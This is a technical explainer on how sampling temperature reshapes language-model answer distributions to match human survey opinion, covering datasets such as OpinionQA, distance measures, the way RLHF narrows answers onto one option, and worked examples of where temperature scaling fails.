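# Sampling temperature as a tool for matching language-model answers to human opinion distributions

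## What does it mean for a model's answers to match human opinion, and what does temperature change?

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much a language model's output varies across repeated runs on the same input. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities. Raising the temperature makes those probabilities more equal, and lowering it makes the most likely token even more likely. Many chat models answer a question nearly the same way every time, an effect of the training that turns them into assistants, whereas people's answers differ. Researchers who give survey questions to language models use temperature to bring the spread of the models' answers closer to the spread among people.

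A model's answers match human opinion to the extent that its answer distribution agrees with the human opinion distribution. The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted where the survey supplies weights. The model's distribution is the share of probability, or of repeated samples, that it gives to each option. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes an example from a Pew Research Center survey of US adults. The survey asked what priority they would give to increasing spending for education if they were deciding what the federal government should do to improve life for future generations. Of those who answered, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done" (shares don't sum to 100% because of rounding). A model that always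 picked "a top priority" would give the most popular answer but match the human distribution poorly, because about 46% of those who answered chose something else.

### How temperature acts on the options

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the options carry letters and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:", the scores of interest are those of the tokens A, B, C and D. A function called the softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The temperature T enters as a divisor of the scores:

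$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of option i, and the sum runs over the options. Setting T above 1 shrinks the gaps between scores, which flattens the distribution, while setting T below 1 widens the gaps and sharpens it.

The same operation has a second form that needs no scores. At T = 1 an option's share p_i is proportional to e to the power z_i, and dividing the exponent by T is the same as taking that quantity to the power 1/T. Therefore

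$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one option is nine times as likely as another at T = 1, it is three times as likely at T = 2, because three is the square root of nine. The other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect this ratio.

Suppose an invented model gives the four education options 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%. The formula then yields these shares:

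| Option | People | Model, T = 0.5 | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 2 | Model, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 66.6% | 32.9% |
| Important, not top | 34.0% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 19.9% | 25.8% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 8.6% | 21.8% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 0.003% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |

As T approaches 0, the exponent 1/T grows without limit and the leading option takes all the probability, so the model gives its top answer every time. At T = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. As T becomes very large, the exponent approaches 0, so every share raised to that power approaches 1 and the options approach equal probability, 25% each in this example. As Jo points out, the order of the options stays the same at every finite temperature, so flattening the distribution can't correct a wrong order.

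The second form uses only shares, so it also works on human answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied a temperature of 0.001 to the opinions of political groups to see what each group would look like if everyone in it held its most common view. On the education item, that means an exponent of 1,000. The ratio of the second option to the first, 34.0 to 53.8, shrinks to about one in 10 to the power 199, so "a top priority" receives virtually the whole share.

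### The survey datasets

The education item comes from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built. It holds about 1,500 multiple-choice questions (they give 1,498, while Jo counts 1,506) from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. Pew recruits the panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 US adults, by writing to a random sample of postal addresses. The polls ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, driverless vehicles, privacy and family life, and each drew between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. Pew supplies the individual answers, demographic details and survey weights, which Santurkar and colleagues used to compute a human opinion distribution for the whole panel and for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

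Questionnaires need some adapting before a model can answer them. Santurkar and colleagues rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one, so that each could stand alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. The prompt consisted of the question, the lettered options in the survey's order, and "Answer:". They took the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. They left the "Refused" option out of this step and compared refusals separately, because a refusal has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

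This procedure does not require collecting repeated answers. The probabilities are the shares that endless sampling at T = 1 would approach if all outputs other than the answer letters were ignored. Santurkar and colleagues measured how much of the total probability fell on those letters. The average varied by model, from at least 30% upwards, and was high for models trained on human feedback. For the models with the lowest averages, the rescaled distribution therefore describes a minority of what the model would write.

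*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, an international counterpart to OpinionQA. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which tracks beliefs across many countries. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Durmus and colleagues give the model each question with its options and record the probability of each option, much as with OpinionQA. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both datasets are widely used for this kind of comparison.

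GlobalOpinionQA reports the distribution of human answers separately for each country, and these distributions can differ widely. When respondents were asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2% in the United States preferred the economy, compared with 48.7% in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave that option 1.35%. Raising that share would at first bring the model closer to all three countries, but no single distribution could match them all. Anyone who claims that a model matches human opinion therefore has to say which population they mean.

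### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The simplest measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move between options to make two distributions the same. For example, the education item's distribution differs from a collapsed one, which puts everything on "a top priority", by 46.2, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9 percentage points across the options. Half the sum of these differences is about 46 points, a distance of 0.46. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) averages this distance over questions and demographic groups to rank models.

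They also report a uniform baseline, which is the distance from the human distribution when every option gets the same probability. It averages 0.363 on their benchmark, which combines OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a set of questions about books, and is 0.38 on the education item. Giving every option 25% requires no knowledge of what people think about education, yet by total variation it is closer to the human distribution than always naming the most popular answer.

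Total variation takes no account of the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a case in which every respondent answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" and a model that always says "not at all" are then equally wrong, with a distance of 1 each, although the first is plainly nearer. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability times distance that must move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into another. They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, with adjustments for answers such as "neither". To turn the collapsed distribution into the human one on the education item, 34.0% of the probability has to move one step, 8.2% two steps and 3.9% three steps:

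0.340 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 + 0.039 × 3 = 0.62

Santurkar and colleagues calculate an alignment score by dividing the distance by 3, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, and subtracting the result from 1. The score in this example is 0.79.

The uniform distribution is further from the public than the collapsed one by the Wasserstein distance, at 0.88, but closer by total variation. It places half its probability on the two lowest priorities, which 12% of respondents chose, and the Wasserstein distance increases with how far the excess probability must move to match the public's answers. Whether flattening appears to help can therefore depend on the measure, and figures from the two measures can't be compared directly. Durmus and colleagues use a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and, like total variation, ignores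 the order of the answers.

Entropy measures something else. It describes how spread out a single distribution is, with no reference to a second one:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. The human answers on education have an entropy of 1.49 bits. The collapsed distribution has 0 bits, and four equally likely options have 2, the maximum. Raising the temperature increases the entropy of an answer distribution unless its options are already equally likely, so one could try to match the survey by raising T until the model's entropy equals the survey's.

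Two distributions can have the same entropy and still disagree, because entropy ignores which option has which share. If the education shares were reversed, so that 53.8% said the spending "should not be done" and 3.9% called it a top priority, the entropy would still be 1.49 bits, but the total variation distance from the original distribution would be 0.76. If one model splits its answers evenly between the first two options and another splits evenly between the last two, both have an entropy of 1 bit, but they never give the same answer.

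Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write that high entropy in a model's answers may reflect real disagreement among people or only the model's uncertainty. They add that a concentrated distribution can be right when the population largely agrees. If 97% of people answer a question the same way, a model that puts nearly all its probability on that answer does not need its distribution flattened.

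### Why anyone wants the match

Matching the spread of human opinion matters in practice because people use language models to simulate it. Meister and colleagues describe researchers who use the models as stand-ins for survey respondents, for instance to pilot a questionnaire before paying people to answer it. If a pilot of the education item returned a hundred identical answers, the researcher would learn which option leads but not the size of the minority, which may be the reason for running the survey. Jo gives the example of a Californian voter who wants to know how a ballot measure is likely to fare. If the model only names the likelier side, the voter doesn't learn how close the vote will be.

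In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three ideals of pluralism for AI systems. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each response to a prompt as a given population is. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and a steerably pluralistic model can faithfully take up a particular perspective on request. The paper argues for pluralism in general partly on technical grounds, because training on human preferences usually fits a model to the average preference and so treats informative variation among people as noise. It also argues, as a matter of values, that AI systems should reflect the diversity of the people they serve.

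A model can meet this definition while misrepresenting the groups within a population. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, one of which favours option A by 80% to 20% while the other rejects it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly, so the total variation distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

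A model can serve a population well without matching its opinions, as several of the researchers who built these tools acknowledge. Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a way to find failures of representation and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately, because a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of representation. Sorensen and colleagues note that a distributionally pluralistic model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, that somebody must choose the target population for a general-purpose assistant, and that random variation is unwelcome where an operator needs tight control, as in customer support.

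The objection is strongest for an assistant that talks to one person at a time, because that person sees only one draw. With a perfect match on the education item, about one user in 26 would hear that the spending should not happen, and none would learn how opinion is divided. An answer that sets out the main positions would serve them better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to give several perspectives in its response, and cites an earlier argument that alignment work should move from distributional to Overton pluralism. The objection is much weaker for a simulated survey, because the researcher reads all the draws together and the result is the share of each answer.

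## Why do post-trained models put almost all their probability on one answer?

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically through instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies, followed by training on human preferences. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and further training makes high-reward replies more probable. Post-training often leaves the model with a collapsed distribution, where almost all the probability is on one answer, even for questions that divide people. Changing the temperature can exactly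 reverse this collapse only under a narrow condition.

### Measurements before and after post-training

Santurkar and colleagues found this narrowing in 2023 when they compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. People's answers varied more, even within one party. Democrats, for example, gave a range of answers about guns. Text-davinci-003 also had a lower alignment score with the US public than davinci, an older OpenAI base model.

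A collapsed model could have settled on a view that few people hold, or on the most common view of some group. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by sharpening each political group's opinion distribution with a temperature of 0.001, which puts almost all the weight on the group's most common answer, and comparing the model's answers with the result. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened opinions of liberals and moderates. For example, they showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. The model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if judged only by its most likely answers, but it left out the disagreement among them.

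The model that Durmus and colleagues tested in the same year is another example. It gave a probability of 1.35% to choosing a strong economy over a good democracy. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, testing 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. A model scores 100 if its answers match the human distribution perfectly by total variation distance, and 0 if they are no closer to it than the uniform baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so developers have since replaced them too.

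Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the post-trained models to write a percentage for each option (a verbalised distribution). They chose this method after testing both on several post-trained models and finding that the written percentages scored higher for every one. The letter probabilities often scored far below zero, much worse than the uniform baseline. Putting almost all the probability on one answer would produce such scores on questions that divide people, though a wrong leading answer would also lower them.

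In their main comparison, Hu and colleagues tested 13 base models against their post-trained versions. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The education item has 1.49 of a possible 2 bits of entropy, or a normalised entropy of 0.75, which is just below the point where post-training stopped helping on average.

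Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect is due to the lower entropy of the post-trained models' answers. They estimated that part at −1.74 points and the remaining direct effect at +6.46, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following. By this estimate, the narrowing does harm, but less than the direct effect helps.

Each pair of models differs in the method of measurement as well as in training, so some of the gain may come from asking for percentages. The base models' advantage on divided questions may also arise partly because any model that spreads its probability evenly will come close to a nearly even split of opinion. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall.

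The scores for OLMo 2, a family of open models, let us follow the change through the stages of post-training. Its developers released versions at each stage, including one trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. These are the SimBench scores by model size, in billions of parameters:

| OLMo 2 version | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
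|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After instruction tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After DPO | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final assistant | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

In the two larger models, the score fell after instruction tuning, and preference training recovered most or all of the loss. In the smallest model, the score fell at every stage. The scores depend on how well each version writes percentages, so they don't isolate the narrowing of probability onto one answer, but they are a reason not to blame preference training for everything that goes wrong after pretraining.

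### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a difference between the pretraining and RLHF objectives. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to something people often write, so a base model has to cover all the common answers. RLHF has no such requirement, so it can remove most of an answer's probability with little penalty if another answer earns a higher reward.

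What holds the process back is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let s_i be the probability of option i before RLHF, p_i its probability afterwards and r_i its reward. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \lambda \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{s_i}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between options can improve the total. This requires log(p_i/s_i) to equal r_i/λ plus a constant that is the same for every option, and therefore

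$$p_i = \frac{s_i\, e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j s_j\, e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

This is the ideal solution. Real training stops before reaching it, and because one network answers every prompt, training can't set the probabilities for each question separately. The formula nevertheless shows the direction of the effect. With two options, A and B, the new ratio is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{s_A}{s_B} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

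Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. Reward models commonly treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other. The odds here are 1.5, so the difference is about 0.41. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1/λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 20% |
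|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.9% |

With λ at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a 60% majority among raters becomes a 98.3% share of the model's answers. The factor depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

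*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes a bias of this kind to the KL penalty and calls its extreme case "preference collapse". To match the raters, the model's shares must be proportional to e to the power r_i, which gives 60% and 40% in the example. RLHF instead makes them proportional to the starting shares times e to the power r_i/λ. This reproduces the raters' split if λ is 1 and the starting shares are equal, and otherwise only by coincidence. A weak penalty nearly eliminates the minority's choice, while a strong one keeps the shares close to those of the starting model, whatever the raters prefer.

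The paper proposes a different regulariser, designed to match preferences. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus is a simple way to get the matching shares. Maximising the average reward plus the entropy, measured with natural logarithms, gives each answer i a share proportional to e to the power of its reward, r_i.

Even a model that matched its raters perfectly wouldn't reproduce a survey, because raters compare an assistant's replies for qualities such as helpfulness and tone rather than giving their views on issues such as education spending. The raters are also a small and unusual group. Santurkar and colleagues note that the crowdworkers described in OpenAI's published work were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none aged 65 or over. The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, which fits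 this profile. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated replies for its commercial models.

### When temperature can undo the training

Taking the RLHF solution to the power 1/T, as temperature does, gives

$$p_i(T) \propto s_i^{1/T}\, e^{r_i/(\lambda T)}$$

Raising T weakens the reward's effect, as a stronger penalty would have done, but unlike the penalty it also flattens the starting distribution.

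For temperature to restore the starting shares exactly, the right-hand side must be proportional to s_i. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r_i = \lambda (T - 1)\log s_i + \text{constant}$$

The reward must therefore be a constant c times the logarithm of the starting probability, plus another constant. RLHF then only raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + c/λ, which is the same as sampling the starting model at a low temperature, and sampling the trained model at T = 1 + c/λ undoes the training.

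An invented example with three answers and λ = 0.1 shows the difference. In the first case, the reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the starting share, so c/λ is 3 and the right temperature is 4. In the second, the three answers have rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Reward follows starting share, T = 1 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
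| Reward follows starting share, T = 4 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Reward independent of starting share, T = 1 | 81.4% | 6.6% | 12.0% |
| Reward independent of starting share, T = 4 | 46.4% | 24.8% | 28.8% |
| Reward independent of starting share, T = 10 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 31.7% |

At T = 1, the two trained models look about equally collapsed onto one answer. Raising the temperature to 4 completely corrects one model's distribution. In the other model, answer 3 remains more probable than answer 2 at every temperature, because the reward reversed their order.

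When a question has only two options, some temperature always restores the starting shares, provided they were unequal and training hasn't changed which option leads, because there is only one ratio to correct. But c, and therefore the temperature needed, can differ between questions, so a single T for a whole survey may still fail.

Evidence suggests that post-training does more than sharpen a model's answer distribution. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. Each prompt described a persona who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a social group, and the model had to complete the persona's opinion of that group. A third of the prompts stated a dislike. About a third of the base models' completions were negative, mostly in response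 to those prompts, compared with about 9% of the post-trained models' completions. If post-training had only made likely answers likelier, negative replies to the prompts that stated a dislike should have become more common, or at least no rarer. This is indirect evidence about survey answers, because the post-trained models received an extra instruction not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant, and the study classified written text instead of measuring option probabilities.

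In a second experiment, Lyman and colleagues gave each model the characteristics of 1,322 survey respondents and asked for four words describing supporters of each US party. The post-trained models' words were more positive and less extreme than the base models'. Post-training moved the answers further from the respondents' own in extremity but closer in references to social groups. A temperature that restored the base model would therefore undo improvements as well as damage.

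Even exactly reversing the effect of post-training would recover only the base model's answers, which can be far from people's, as base models' low SimBench scores show.

### Questions with right answers

The best-known success of adjusting temperature after RLHF is in calibration. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives 70% probability are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but an assistant trained from them with RLHF was badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive RLHF might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature can't fix.

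Under the formula, sampling at T = 2.5 would exactly undo the effect of training if training had raised every starting share to the power 2.5. This might plausibly be roughly true for factual questions, because more probable options in a calibrated base model are more often correct. If raters reward correct answers, the reward will tend to rise with the starting probability. Opinion questions have no correct answer to link reward to starting probability. A rater may favour a cautious reply, or one that shares the rater's own politics, however common that reply was in the base model.

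Calibration is also an easier test to pass than matching human opinion distributions. A factual question has a single correct option, so researchers have to pool many questions to check a model's probabilities, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose people split 90–10 on fifty opinion questions and 50–50 on another fifty. A model that answers 70–30 every time has the right average but is 20 points off on each question.

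More recent work suggests that even on factual questions one temperature may not suit every dataset. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, studied four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen because they were poorly calibrated after preference training. They fitted a temperature for each model in two ways, on general question-answering data and on the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the test. The figures are calibration errors, the average gap between a model's confidence in its leading answer and its accuracy:

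| Model | No correction | T fitted on general data | T fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions reduced the error for all four models, while the one fitted on general data increased it for two of them. The models are small and the test questions all have right answers, so we can't tell from these results how well temperature works on surveys. But the results suggest that researchers who want to match public opinion should fit the temperature to survey answers rather than reuse one that worked on exam questions.

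## Why does flattening give the wrong shape?

Even choosing the best temperature separately for each question, with its survey result already known, leaves a gap between the model's answers and people's on most questions with three or more options. Temperature adjusts the probabilities of all the options by the same rule, but a collapsed model usually underrates some options far more than others.

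### What temperature can and can't change

Let q_i be the model's share for option i at T = 1, and q_i(T) its share at temperature T. Scaling raises each share to the power 1/T and divides by a common total. The total cancels when one share is divided by another, so taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{q_i(T)}{q_j(T)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{q_i}{q_j}$$

Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair of options by the same number, where the log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' shares.

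The log-odds of i against j are positive when the model gives i the higher probability and negative when it gives j the higher probability. Dividing them by a positive temperature doesn't change their sign, so temperature never changes the order of the options. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommends temperature scaling for image and text classifiers partly because it corrects a model's confidence while leaving the top-ranked answer, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged.

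Changing the temperature keeps a model's answers in the same order of likelihood, so it can't correct an order that is wrong, as it often is on survey questions. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. They compared the model's most likely option with the most popular human one, scoring 1 for a match, 0 for the opposite end of the scale and proportionate values in between. The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. A miss lowers the score by at most one point, so the most likely option must have been wrong at least 19% to 25% of the time, depending on the model. The true rate is probably higher, because a miss by one step on a four-point scale lowers the score by only a third of a point.

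*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction applying a fixed linear formula to the scores that never changes the leading answer. Any other linear correction can fix a wrong leading answer on some questions, but it can also displace a right one on others.

The log-odds rule also limits which distributions temperature can produce. Given the shares at T = 1, each temperature produces exactly one distribution, so the reachable distributions form a single curve, running from everything on the top option to equal shares for all options. With four options, three shares can vary freely and the fourth is whatever remains, so the possible distributions fill a three-dimensional space, and almost none of them lie on the curve.

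Mattei and Loureiro describe the curve that temperature traces as the distributions closest to the original model, by KL divergence, at each level of entropy. This explains why the curve so often misses the human answers. Temperature adds the required spread while changing the model's distribution as little as possible, and it uses no information about what people think.

An option with a share of exactly zero stays at zero at every temperature, because zero to any positive power is zero. So if a researcher collects a hundred identical answers and applies the formula to the observed shares, the shares don't change.

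The proofs also assume that each option is a single token, such as a letter. When the model writes its answers in words, temperature acts on each token in turn, which can change the order of whole answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with "very" 60% of the time and "mixed" 40% of the time, and follows "very" with "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10% of the time. At T = 1, "very good" leads "mixed" by 54% to 40%. At T = 2, "mixed" leads by 45% to 41%, because flattening makes both "very" and the "good" that follows it less likely. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which raising the temperature even lowers the entropy over part of the range.

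### Two options

With two options there is only one ratio to correct, so temperature can match people exactly whenever the model favours the same side. If h_1 and h_2 are the human shares, the log-odds rule gives the temperature directly:

$$T = \frac{\log(q_1/q_2)}{\log(h_1/h_2)}$$

Near a 50–50 split, a difference of a few points in opinion can multiply the required temperature several times. On the GlobalOpinionQA question about a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. If we treat those as the only two answers, the model favoured democracy by about 73 to 1. Respondents in the United States favoured democracy by 58.8% to 41.2%, and the formula gives a temperature of about 12. In Turkey the split was 51.3% to 48.7%, which requires a temperature above 80. An exactly even split would require an infinite temperature.

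In Russia, 83.1% of respondents preferred the economy. The human log-odds have the opposite sign from the model's, so the formula gives a negative number, which is not a valid temperature. Flattening always brings the model closer, but only as far as 50–50, which is still 33 points off. Jo fitted a temperature to each OpinionQA question separately and capped T at 10 because of such cases.

A model's answers can have the same spread as human answers but a different distribution. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had gpt-3.5-turbo judge whether short texts were offensive or abusive, and compared its yes-or-no answers with those of human annotators. On a few texts, the model's answers had the same entropy as the annotators' but very different shares of "yes" and "no". With two options, this can happen only if one distribution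 is the mirror image of the other, for example if 80% of annotators answered "yes" and 80% of the model's answers were "no".

### Three or more options

A third option adds a second ratio, and the same T has to correct both. For the scaled model to equal the human distribution, every pair of options must satisfy

$$\log\frac{h_i}{h_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{q_i}{q_j}$$

Changing the temperature can reproduce the human distribution only if the logarithms of the human shares are a straight-line function of the logarithms of the model's shares. Two points always lie on a line, so with two options, temperature can match the human shares as long as the model ranks the options in the same order as people do. With three or more options, the points rarely lie on a line.

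For example, an invented collapsed model might give the education item's four options 97%, 2.5%, 0.4% and 0.1%. This degree of collapse is realistic. The model's entropy is 11% of the maximum, and Liu and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1's option probabilities on three survey datasets work out to about 9%, compared with 75% for people. The invented model also ranks the options in the right order, so only the sizes of the gaps between them can keep flattening from matching the human distribution.

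| Ratio to correct | Model | People | T that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A top priority" to "important, not top" | 38.8 | 1.58 | 8.0 |
| "A top priority" to "a lower priority" | 242.5 | 6.56 | 2.9 |
| "A top priority" to "should not be done" | 970 | 13.8 | 2.6 |

The temperature in the first row is log 38.8 (3.66) divided by log 1.58 (0.46). The three temperatures disagree because the model and the public have their largest gaps in different places. Among people, the first two options are close and the big drop comes after the second. The model's biggest drop comes right after the first, because it gives "important, but not a top priority" a probability almost as low as those of the unpopular options. Raising the temperature shrinks all the log-probability gaps by the same factor, so the model's biggest drop stays after the first option.

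The next table shows the results at several temperatures. The total variation distances compare each column with the human answers. The mean uses codes from 1 for "a top priority" to 4 for "should not be done". The last row gives the results for a model with its first two shares swapped, so that it gives 2.5% to "a top priority" and 97% to "important, but not a top priority".

| | People | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 8 | All equal |
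|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 97.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% | 54.5% | 39.1% | 25% |
| Important, not top | 34.0% | 2.5% | 12.8% | 19.0% | 21.9% | 24.7% | 25% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 25% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 16.5% | 25% |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
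| Mean | 1.62 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| Distance, first two shares exchanged | | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Flattening reduces the distance from 0.43 to 0.12 at about T = 4. The share for "a top priority" is then almost exactly right. But "important, but not a top priority" gets 22% instead of 34%, and the two unpopular options together get 24% instead of 12%. A researcher using this model to pilot the survey would find twice as much opposition or indifference to education spending as there is.

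The best temperature is the one at which the top option has its human share. Just below it, only the second option has too little probability, so the distance equals that option's shortfall. Raising T reduces the shortfall by moving some of the top option's probability to the second. Above the best temperature, the distance increases because the top option also falls short and the excess on the unpopular options keeps growing.

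Raising the temperature also never gives the second option the 34% share it has among the public. Its share of the model's answers peaks at 25.2%, at a temperature of about 20, and then falls back towards 25%.

When the first two shares are swapped, the distance never falls below about 0.29, which it reaches at a temperature of about 12. At that temperature, each of the four options has between 19% and 34%. The fitted temperature reduces the error from putting two options in the wrong order, but it does so by removing most of the information in the model's answer, including the parts that were right.

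Temperature fails on the invented model, but it would correct some other collapsed models perfectly. For any survey question with no ties and no zeros, such a model can be constructed by raising the human shares to a high power and rescaling them. If that model put 97% on "a top priority", it would have to give "a lower priority" less than 0.0001%, because people choose that option much less often than the first two. The invented model gives it 0.4%. Post-training would produce the required pattern only if it sharpened a distribution that already had the human shape, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that.

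### Choosing the best temperature

Total variation distance is one way to define the best temperature, and KL divergence is another. KL divergence has the advantage that its minimum satisfies a simple condition, which also shows what error is left. The divergence of the scaled model from the human distribution is

$$D = \sum_i h_i \log\frac{h_i}{q_i(T)}$$

Write b for 1/T. Since q_i(T) is q_i to the power b divided by the sum of all such powers,

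$$D = \sum_i h_i\log h_i \;-\; b\sum_i h_i \log q_i \;+\; \log\sum_j q_j^{\,b}$$

The first term does not depend on b. Differentiating the other two and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_i h_i \log q_i = \sum_i q_i(T) \log q_i$$

The left side is the average log-probability, under the original model, of the answers that people give. The right side is the same average for the answers that the scaled model gives. Multiplying both sides by b and subtracting the logarithm of the common total turns log q_i into log q_i(T), so the condition can also be written as

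$$\sum_i h_i \log q_i(T) = \sum_i q_i(T) \log q_i(T)$$

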